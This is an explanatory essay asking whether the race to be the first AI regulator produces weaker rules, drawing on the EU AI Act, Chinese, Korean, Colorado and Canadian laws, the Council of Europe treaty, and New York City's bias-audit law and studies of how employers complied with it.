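# Does the race to be the first AI regulator produce weaker rules?

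## The laws in question and how a law becomes enforceable

AI regulation consists of binding rules that governments write specifically for artificial intelligence. It adds to older laws on privacy, discrimination and product safety, which cover part of what AI systems do. Most of it is recent. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, proposed a general AI law in April 2021. Chinese regulators issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of that year. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in Parliament in June 2022, and in 2024 the US state of Colorado and then South Korea passed AI statutes.

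Nearly all of these laws have been described as firsts. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still calls the EU law the "first-ever comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide". Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, counted the Chinese rules among the world's first binding national regulations on AI. Colorado was the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Asia News Network headlined its article on South Korea's rules *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

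By December 2026, several of these laws had had little practical effect. Canada's bill had died in Parliament. Colorado had repealed its statute before its requirements applied. South Korea's law was in force, but the government had suspended most investigations and fines under it. The EU had postponed its law's main duties to December 2027 and August 2028. China's rules did take effect, though regulators softened the one on chatbots before finalising it.

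Governments may have hurried because they valued being first, and the hurry may have produced weak rules. But AI also changed a good deal while legislators were drafting, companies lobbied, and a law on a new subject is hard to write at any speed, so these factors could also explain weak rules. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to know what else must happen after a parliament passes a law before an authority can fine anyone under it.

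### Regulating by risk

Most of these laws are risk-based, meaning a company's duties grow with the harm its AI could do. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The legislators sorted uses of AI into tiers in advance, so nobody has to calculate the risk case by case. The European Commission describes four tiers. The first is nine practices that the Act bans outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second is high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties. The third is limited-risk uses, where the duties are mainly about transparency, and the fourth is everything else, which the Act does not regulate. Chinese regulators instead wrote a separate set of rules for each technology that worried them, first for recommendation algorithms, then for synthetic images and video, and then for chatbots.

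Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on what people use it for. Suppose a small company sells Shortlist, a program that, like many real products, reads job applications and ranks the candidates for an employer. Shortlist is high-risk in the EU because employment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, along with education, credit, policing and several others. The same ranking code would fall into the bottom tier if it sorted holiday photographs. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device. South Korea's term is "high-impact". Colorado's 2026 law drops the label "high-risk" and covers any technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person's job, housing, loan or the like, so it would cover Shortlist too.

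General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly, since a model that can draft a poem, write code and rank job applicants has no single use to classify. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the Parliament and the Council of member states added one during negotiations, and that this chapter regulates models by their capabilities. If Shortlist runs on another company's large language model, both companies have duties under the Act. The Commission supervises the model's provider, and a national authority supervises Shortlist's maker. If one company makes both the model and the hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office now supervises both, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

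### From bill to fine

Suppose Shortlist marks down applicants with a gap in their employment history, and therefore ranks women lower than men with the same skills. Existing discrimination law may cover this, but what has to exist before an authority can fine Shortlist's maker under an AI law?

A bill must pass before it can be enforced. While it is only a proposal, Shortlist's maker has no obligations under it, though a cautious company might start keeping records. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a larger bill called C-27, never got past this stage. DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) reported that every pending bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025.

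After adopting a law, a legislature can still delay or replace it before it takes effect. Colorado's governor signed the state's first AI law, which covered hiring tools, in May 2024. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, so the original "will not take effect" (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Employers using Shortlist therefore never owed applicants anything under the original law.

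A law's duties bind from their date of application, which in the EU can come years after the law enters into force. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It became part of EU law that day, and officials could begin to set up what it needed, but Shortlist's maker still had no duties. The EU gave different parts of the Act different dates of application. The first bans applied from 2 February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine the providers of those models until a year later. On 2 August 2026, the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the parts of the Act that already applied, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

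The duties on the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were also due to apply from that day, and the duties on high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

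Even then, the Act may not apply to Shortlist. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. A version of Shortlist that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on sale unchanged, even to new customers, without meeting the high-risk duties. The main exception is that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

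Many statutes also need secondary rules, which the executive writes as decrees, regulations and guidelines under powers the statute gives it. A framework law is a statute that sets only general duties and leaves the definitions and detail to such rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act is one, and its official title begins with "Framework Act". Moore, writing for the law firm Cooley, describes its requirements as high-level, with the technical details of compliance left to decrees from the Ministry of Science and ICT. For example, foreign companies above a certain size need a representative in the country. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists the thresholds in the ministry's decree: total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. A Berlin company that made Shortlist and had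 Korean customers could not tell from the general duty alone whether it needed a representative in Korea.

Colorado's new law leaves a similar but smaller gap. An employer that rejects someone with Shortlist's help must describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The required contents of that description depend partly on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

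Legislatures have good reason to write laws this way, because a ministry can usually revise a decree faster than a parliament can amend a statute, which matters when the technology changes quickly. But legislators then vote on duties whose content nobody knows yet, and if the secondary rules never arrive, those duties may remain undefined.

A legal duty to manage quality or test for bias doesn't specify which test to run or what result is good enough. Technical standards fill in that detail, and in the EU these are largely harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC. Expert committees draft it, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the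 legal duties it covers, which the Commission's *General FAQ* calls a "presumption of conformity".

The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal published its reference on 14 October, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes its subject as governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle. So Shortlist's maker can now look up how to organise its records and responsibilities. It will have to wait for guidance on other matters, because the remaining standards were still in development in October 2026.

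Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, and a duty can bind companies even if no standard exists. But without a standard, each company has to decide for itself what counts as adequate testing, and an inspector who disagrees has no agreed measure to cite. Small companies and small regulators probably suffer most from this.

Enforcement also requires inspectors. Under the AI Act, each member state needs a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that test and certify them. A rejected applicant's complaint about Shortlist has to reach an official with the power to demand the company's test records and the training to understand them. In many countries those officials were not in place on time. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*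 (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, list late national authorities and late standards among the reasons for the postponement. Colorado did not need a new agency because it gave enforcement to its attorney general under the state's existing consumer protection law.

Once all of this is in place, an authority can open a case, but it may still have to take further steps before it can impose a fine. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, Colorado's attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix it before suing. The Commission must send the provider of a general-purpose model its preliminary findings and hear the reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In South Korea, the ministry has generally deferred both fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year, so it won't normally be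 building cases during that time.

The maximum fines differ greatly. A company that fails to label AI-generated content in South Korea can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,400, according to Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first penalty under any of these laws will show how an authority, and later a court, interprets the vaguer duties.

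These stages can overlap. A timetable from the Council of the European Union shows that the Commission requested its standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. If the standards bodies had met that deadline, companies would have had well over a year to prepare. A government can therefore pass a law early and still have the rest ready in time, but only if the slower work meets a schedule that legislators set before they knew how long it would take.

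### The instruments and their status

The table lists the main instruments by the date a government proposed, issued or adopted them. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay the start of Colorado's 2026 law.

| Date | Government | Instrument | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EU | Proposal for the AI Act | Became law in 2024, with an added chapter on general-purpose models |
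| December 2021 | China | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | Took effect on 1 March 2022 |
| June 2022 | Canada | AIDA, part of Bill C-27 | Died on 6 January 2025 |
| November 2022 | China | Provisions on "deep synthesis" (synthetic text, images, audio and video) | Took effect on 10 January 2023 |
| July 2023 | China | Interim measures on generative AI services | Took effect on 15 August 2023, less strict than the April draft |
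| May 2024 | Colorado | Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | Never applied; the legislature replaced it in May 2026 |
| July 2024 | EU | AI Act | Bans, model duties and most transparency duties apply; high-risk duties wait until 2027 and 2028 |
| December 2024 | South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026; most fines and investigations on hold for at least a year |
| March 2025 | China | Measures on labelling AI-generated content | Took effect on 1 September 2025 |
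| January 2026 | South Korea | Enforcement decree under the AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| May 2026 | Colorado | Automated decision-making law (SB 26-189) | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| July 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus on AI | In force since 27 July 2026 |

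## What "first" means and why governments want it

An AI law can be the first to be proposed, passed, brought into force or enforced, and it can be the first in its region or the first for one kind of AI. A first-mover claim is a government's statement that its AI rule is the first of some kind, whether or not that is true. The EU, China and South Korea can each truthfully make a different first-mover claim.

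| Sense of "first" | Who can claim it | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Binding national rules for one class of system | China, for recommendation algorithms (in force March 2022) | The rules cover no other kind of AI |
| Comprehensive law adopted by a major economy | EU (2024) | Its high-risk duties don't apply until 2027 and 2028 |
| General law in force as a whole, ahead of the EU's | South Korea (January 2026) | Most fines and investigations are on hold |
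| Comprehensive law passed by a US state | Colorado (May 2024) | The law never applied |
| Binding international treaty | Council of Europe (2024) | The treaty is not in force |

Even the EU AI Act's date of adoption is open to argument. In the explanatory report to its own AI treaty, the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, dates the Act to 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament voted for it. The Act's official title gives the date as 13 June. Colorado's governor signed the state's AI law in May, so whether the EU or Colorado was first depends on which date is used.

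Brazil complicates the question of who proposed a general AI law first. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed an AI bill in September 2021. The bill dated from 2020, a year before the European Commission's proposal. It did not become law, and in 2022 the Senate asked a commission to write a new one.

A government that is too late to be first in one category can usually claim to be first in a narrower one. News reports presented Italy's 2025 law as the first national one in the EU, Vietnam's as the first in Southeast Asia and Kazakhstan's as the first in Central Asia. The Canadian province of Saskatchewan introduced a bill on 17 November 2026 (Simes, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting use of fake AI content to deceive public*). The province calls it Canada's first legislative framework for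 deceptive AI (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*).

That claim depends heavily on the word "framework". Neighbouring Alberta had already drafted a bill against deepfakes, with fines of up to $100,000 for organisations. Biometric Update's *Alberta crafts laws to crack down on deepfake misinformation, exploitation* described even Alberta as catching up with its neighbours. Saskatchewan's bill may well be broader than these measures, but it is still only a bill, so it is at most the first of its kind to be proposed.

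Nobody polices how governments word their claims to be first. Smuha (2021) similarly argues in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* that governments that boast of leading the world in AI can define AI very broadly and "easily get away with it".

### Status, influence and investment

Governments might want to be first to gain recognition, influence other countries' rules, or attract investment. Most governments probably want some of each. The motives matter because each gives a government a different reason to care whether its law works.

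A government that wants status from regulating AI gets most of it on the day it announces the law. Coming second brings much less status, and whether anyone enforces the law five years later hardly affects it. If the deadline is close and the definitions aren't ready, such a government has a reason to pass the law anyway and leave the definitions for later.

Influence takes longer, because foreign companies have to comply with the rules or foreign legislators have to copy them. The EU's model is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its 2016 privacy law, which many countries imitated. In June 2019 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called on the next Commission to deliver "regulation similar to the General Data Protection Regulation" for AI. Smuha takes this as a sign that Europe wanted to set the standard for AI as well. That is a reasonable reading, though Merkel asked for a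 law that would make AI serve humanity and didn't say it had to be the first. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, argues that the EU and China have a particular interest in this kind of influence because they trail in the technology. For China this is at best a partial explanation, since its early rules also had domestic causes.

The investment argument for regulating first is that clear rules tell companies what they must do and make customers more willing to buy. In 2019 the Commission wrote that its ethical approach "aims at building a competitive advantage for European AI companies". A survey by the consultancy Capgemini, which Smuha cites, found that consumers were more loyal to companies with ethical AI and willing to spend more with them. Critics answered that the GDPR had left Europe further behind the US and China. A government that wants investment might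 equally decide to regulate lightly or to wait. An early law provides certainty only if companies can tell what it requires, and they often can't when a framework law's decrees have not yet been issued.

### From a race to AI to a race to regulate it

Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, finished her paper before the Commission proposed the AI Act, when most governments had published only voluntary ethics guidelines. Her argument starts from the "race to AI", the competition between countries to develop and use the technology. To do well, a country needs people to adopt AI products, and they are reluctant to adopt ones they don't trust. Rules that reduce the risks can therefore help it compete. She concluded that the race to AI was also setting off a race to regulate it.

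She then explained why a government would want to go first. Suppose the EU requires bias tests for hiring software. Shortlist's maker in Berlin has to run them, and so does a Toronto company that sells similar software in Canada and Europe. A second Toronto company that sells only in Canada doesn't have to, so its costs are lower. The exporter then lobbies the Canadian government to require the same tests at home. If it succeeds, Canada ends up with European rules, which the Berlin company already knows how to meet.

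This only works if the first regulator has a large market that is open to foreign companies, as Smuha noted. The EU has one, but South Korea's and Colorado's are much smaller, so her argument gives them less reason to hurry. The Toronto exporter could also lobby the EU to drop the tests, which would save it more money than having them imposed on its rival.

Would this competition lead to good rules? The classic argument that it could comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns competing for residents through their local policies. People move to the town they prefer, and over time the better policies win. Smuha draws five conditions from the later literature and checks each against AI:

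- Governments must be free to set their own rules. They are, because no international body can overrule them on AI.
- Information about how well each set of rules works must be freely available. In practice it takes a team of specialist lawyers to compare them.
- Governments must be able to change course quickly when they see a better rule. A town might manage this, but the EU needs the cooperation of 27 member states.
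- Companies and workers must be able to move cheaply. AI companies may depend on factories or large data centres, and workers need visas.
- One country's rules must not do much harm to other countries. This fails if a country exports AI whose harms are felt only abroad, such as tools for meddling in elections.

She found it doubtful that these conditions held, and pointed out that there was little empirical evidence either way.

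Speed makes things worse, because Tiebout's process depends on governments learning from each other's results. The first government to regulate has no results to learn from, and neither do those that follow closely. South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in late December 2024, about five weeks before the first of the EU's bans applied, so Korean legislators could read the EU's AI Act but couldn't yet see how it worked.

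Governments could avoid this by agreeing on common rules, and Smuha saw signs of that too. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed a set based on them a month later. But she worried that a common rule that turned out to be bad would be bad everywhere, with no alternative to compare it with. She favoured common rules where harm crosses borders and competition elsewhere.

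### When moving first helps

Siegmann and Anderljung looked more closely at the first-mover advantage in August 2022, while studying the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad through companies that apply them worldwide or governments that copy them. They thought going first would help the EU in two ways. Other governments would be less likely to pass conflicting rules. And if one later passed a rule that was stricter in some respect, companies would probably keep following the EU's rules everywhere else, because they would already have paid to comply.

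Much of that payment is a fixed cost. Once Shortlist's maker has rebuilt its software to keep records and let a recruiter override the ranking, it can sell the same version in Brazil at little extra cost. Siegmann and Anderljung put the cost of compliance at up to 17% of the investment in a high-risk system, or €170,000 on a €1 million system.

Moving early can also protect a government from other countries' influence. By one assessment, the EU had somewhat less chance of shaping Chinese law because China had already adopted its own AI rules.

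However, they didn't think the EU had to be the first to pass a comprehensive law. The EU legislates slowly, so they expected that smaller jurisdictions might pass one sooner. The EU might still keep its advantage, because it had already published a draft and the policy papers behind it, and other governments could make their own laws compatible with those.

If this is right, the EU had secured part of the benefit by April 2021, and its influence did not depend on finishing the negotiations quickly. But few companies will rebuild a product to meet a bill that may still change, so the fixed-cost advantage depends on a final law with firm dates. The EU has given up some of that advantage by postponing its high-risk duties, because companies that hadn't yet paid to comply can now wait to see what other governments require.

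They also treated timing as a minor factor. They gave more weight to the size of the EU market, the strictness of the rules, the cost of making separate versions of a product, and the EU's capacity to write clear rules and enforce them. They were unsure about enforcement because the Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 extra staff.

A government that wants influence has some reason to slow down and get the law right, because a law that nobody can enforce does little to change what companies do, but a government that wants status has much less reason to. If racing does weaken rules, the effect should be strongest where governments mainly want status, though it is hard to tell when they do.

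### Four days in autumn 2023

Three major AI initiatives appeared within four days in late 2023, which may be evidence of the status motive. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government. The same day the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the technology's risks.

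Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, calls gatherings like this "AI summit pageantry". She argues that governments are competing to set the agenda, and that "a rush to be the first to regulate" is producing a confusing mass of overlapping initiatives. Her evidence is mainly that the summits led to symbolic declarations and voluntary commitments. This is true of Bletchley, but it doesn't show why the hosts wanted a summit, because any text that both the US and China would sign would probably have been vague.

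Officials' statements are more telling, though they suggest several motives. A week before the summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". In the same speech he announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute. He evidently liked being first, but with an institute and a summit rather than a law. On 1 November the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, said in London that America could build global consensus on AI in a way no other country could. That claim to leadership fits a wish for influence at least as well as a wish for status.

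Ordinary scheduling explains much of the rest. The G7 had begun its work in May under Japan's presidency, which ended with the year. The White House had said in July that it was preparing an executive order, and in August the British government had announced the date of its summit. All three efforts followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it isn't surprising that they finished around the same time. The OECD adopted a revised definition of an AI system on 8 November, less than a week after the summit, and it probably wasn't trying to upstage anyone.

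The evidence of a race would be stronger if White House records showed that officials had planned to sign the order in December, moved it forward once they knew the date of the British summit, and cut a section that wasn't ready. That would show that rivalry had changed the order's timing and content. Even then, the aim might have been influence rather than status, since Harris had more to bargain with in London once the order was signed. Officials would show a desire for status more clearly if they gave up something useful just to be first, or lost interest in a rule once another government had adopted it. The public timetable shows neither, so these four days are weak evidence that governments were racing for status. They are even weaker evidence about whether racing produces worse laws, because the G7 code and the Bletchley declaration were never meant to be binding. The executive order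 did create some binding duties, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The first AI treaty

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. In *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, called it the "first-ever international legally binding treaty" of its kind. The claim is accurate, because earlier international texts such as the OECD's principles were voluntary. But the convention binds only governments, and it leaves them a great deal of choice.

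Governments that join must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024) allows a government either to apply the convention's principles or to take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these measures need not include new legislation and can be voluntary. The convention would therefore apply to a city council that used Shortlist to hire staff, but if a supermarket used it, the government might be able to respond with a voluntary code.

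The convention also leaves out national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It requires governments to uphold existing human rights where AI is involved, but creates no new ones. Governments must set up independent oversight with adequate powers and resources, and report on their progress within two years of joining. They negotiate any disagreements about what the convention means.

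The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the Framework Convention on AI did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warned that the convention's unclear scope made the law less predictable, an especially serious problem given how much AI private companies develop and use. Csernatoni thought the convention lacked a robust way to check compliance or enforce it.

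Haste does not obviously explain any of this. In September 2019 the Council of Europe set up a committee to study a possible AI treaty, so the work took nearly five years. The negotiators included the US, Canada, Japan and Israel as well as European governments, and a text that left private companies to each government's discretion was presumably easier for all of them to accept. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova likewise attributes the treaty's handling of public and private actors to the setting of the negotiations.

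When the convention opened for signature in September 2024, the Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, according to Leblanc's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention*. By 23 October 2026 there were 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months (Council of Europe, 2024). Even if four more governments had ratified the next day, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

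The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and declared that it would use the AI Act to apply the convention to private companies. Two months later it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The main protections the EU has promised under the convention will therefore not apply to a supermarket that uses Shortlist until December 2027.

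## What makes a rule weak

People call AI laws weak for different reasons. The Council of Europe's treaty largely lets each government decide how to treat private companies, South Korea has put most fines on hold, and Colorado's first law never applied. Haste might cause one of these problems without causing the others, so they are worth measuring separately.

Enforceability is whether an authority has the power, information, staff and clear duties it needs to detect and punish breaches. Technical depth is how precisely a rule specifies what companies must measure, test or build, in terms that engineers can apply and inspectors can check. Durability is whether a rule lasts without being repealed, postponed or narrowed, both before and after it takes effect.

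| Dimension | What to check | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceability | Who may inspect companies and demand their records? | The authority has to wait for complaints |
| Enforceability | Can an outsider tell which companies the rule covers? | Companies decide for themselves and needn't explain |
| Enforceability | How does the largest fine compare with the cost of obeying? | Paying the fine is cheaper |
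| Technical depth | Do the statute or its secondary rules define the key terms? | The definitions are vague or don't exist yet |
| Technical depth | Does the rule name a test method? | It asks only for "appropriate" testing |
| Durability | Did the duties apply on the date first set? | The government postponed them |
| Durability | Did anyone cut duties before they applied? | Companies never had to meet the original rule |

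These checks are rough, because a large maximum fine matters little if nobody imposes it, and courts can give a vague term a clear meaning over time. But a reader can apply most of them using the text of a law and a few public documents.

### Leniency, narrow scope and flexibility

A rule can be lenient, requiring little of companies, without being weak in any of these senses. Suppose a law only required employers to tell applicants that Shortlist would rank them. It would do little for the women Shortlist marks down, but the duty would be clear, and an inspector could check compliance by applying for a job.

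Narrow rules can be strong too. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces a Fair Workweek Law, which governs shift scheduling in fast food and retail. Employers must keep records for at least three years and let DCWP inspect them on 14 days' notice, according to Fox Rothschild's *NYC Fast Food and Retail Employers Pay Nearly $2 Million*. The law firm adds that the city's current administration, which treats this law as a priority, has secured more than $8.5 million in restitution for workers since January 2026. In a campaign against employment agencies that charge job seekers upfront fees, DCWP won $2,266,500 in civil penalties from one agency.

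Flexibility can be hard to tell apart from weakness. Letting a ministry revise a test method doesn't weaken a rule as long as some method is always in force. A rule is weaker if it gives companies duties that nobody has defined yet. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to a package of AI bills in New York City partly because several relied on standards that didn't exist yet. It argued that companies "cannot reasonably evaluate legal obligations" on that basis (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber has an interest in delaying regulation, but its point is fair.

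A strictly worded rule can also be almost impossible to enforce. When New York City passed a law on hiring software at the end of 2021, three lawyers who advise employers warned that it would make many tools "challenging, if not infeasible" to use (Freedberg, Ray and Paretti, in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools*). In practice, the law posed little risk to most employers.

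### Which tools Local Law 144 covers

That law, Local Law 144, was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). City officials are still proud of this, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) uses the phrase "first-in-the-nation". The City Council passed the bill on 10 November 2021 under a "message of necessity" from the mayor, which lets councillors skip the usual waiting period before a vote. The mayor then let it become law without signing it. The Council was evidently in a hurry, but its term ended that December and unfinished bills would have lapsed, so its haste isn't good evidence that it was racing other governments.

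New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The statute defines such a tool as a computational process, based on machine learning, statistics or similar techniques, that produces a simple output such as a score or a recommendation. The employer must also use the output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The statute doesn't explain "substantially". DCWP did so in rules that it completed in April 2023, which list three ways of using a tool that count:

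- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer combines it with other criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer lets it overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement.

Whether the law covers Shortlist therefore depends on how the employer uses it. If a bank interviews only the 20 candidates whom Shortlist ranks highest, it is relying on the output alone and needs an audit. A hospital might buy the same program but also have a recruiter read and rate every application, and give the recruiter's rating and Shortlist's score equal weight. Because the score doesn't outweigh the recruiter's rating, the hospital needs no audit and doesn't have to tell anyone that it uses Shortlist.

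### The bias audit

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to the bank, and Shortlist puts forward 60 of the women and 100 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. That is well below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators and courts often use to identify possible discrimination that calls for a closer look.

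When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and uses the share of each group that scored above it. In a worked example in DCWP's rules, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median on a tool that rates "culture fit", which gives women a ratio of 0.82. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for each combination of these.

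Some of these combinations are very small. The culture-fit example has only four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of them scored above the median, which gives the group a ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been about 0.67. The rules let an auditor leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men are 2.4% of the 168 people in the example, so the auditor would have to publish their ratio.

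The rules also leave much to the auditor. They don't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An auditor can leave out some historical data, such as a particular year, as long as the published results disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's auditing company ran into related problems when it turned the law's tests into software. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), lists data quality, coverage of demographic groups and choice of metrics among the matters that needed attention.

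Local Law 144 is moderately strong on technical depth. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratios, which a general duty to "test for bias" would not ensure, but they could still choose different data.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The bank can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using Shortlist without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply. This is leniency rather than a lack of technical depth, because the city could have added a minimum without changing the test. The leniency makes enforcement awkward, because an employer that complies by publishing a ratio of 0.6 also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination.

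### Counting the employers that complied

Few employers published anything at first. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* could find results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

Wright and colleagues searched more systematically. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, and trained 155 Cornell students to search as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to half an hour per employer looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers asked them to record anything that might be relevant, then removed the false positives.

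Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and other industries may use these tools more or less often. To catch mistakes, the researchers had the employers emailed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two sent audits that the search had missed.

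The study can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers that posted nothing were breaking the law. An employer may post nothing legally because it doesn't use hiring software, or because it uses Shortlist as the hospital does, in a way the law doesn't cover. It may also be breaking the law, either because it has never heard of it or because it paid for an audit and hid the result. Its website looks the same in every case. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but they couldn't work out a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

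An inspector who looks only at websites has the same problem. To show that the hospital is breaking the law, the inspector would have to find out how much weight its recruiters really give to the score, and the hospital may not have written this down, since the law doesn't require it to.

The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Hiding a bad result could be rational. The city's fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool all year could in theory cost up to $547,500, but a federal discrimination case could cost far more and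 was probably more likely.

Some audits may be missing because employers stopped using the hiring tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city had not yet brought any enforcement actions. So the law changed what some companies did. It is unclear whether this made hiring fairer, since recruiters can be biased too.

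### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

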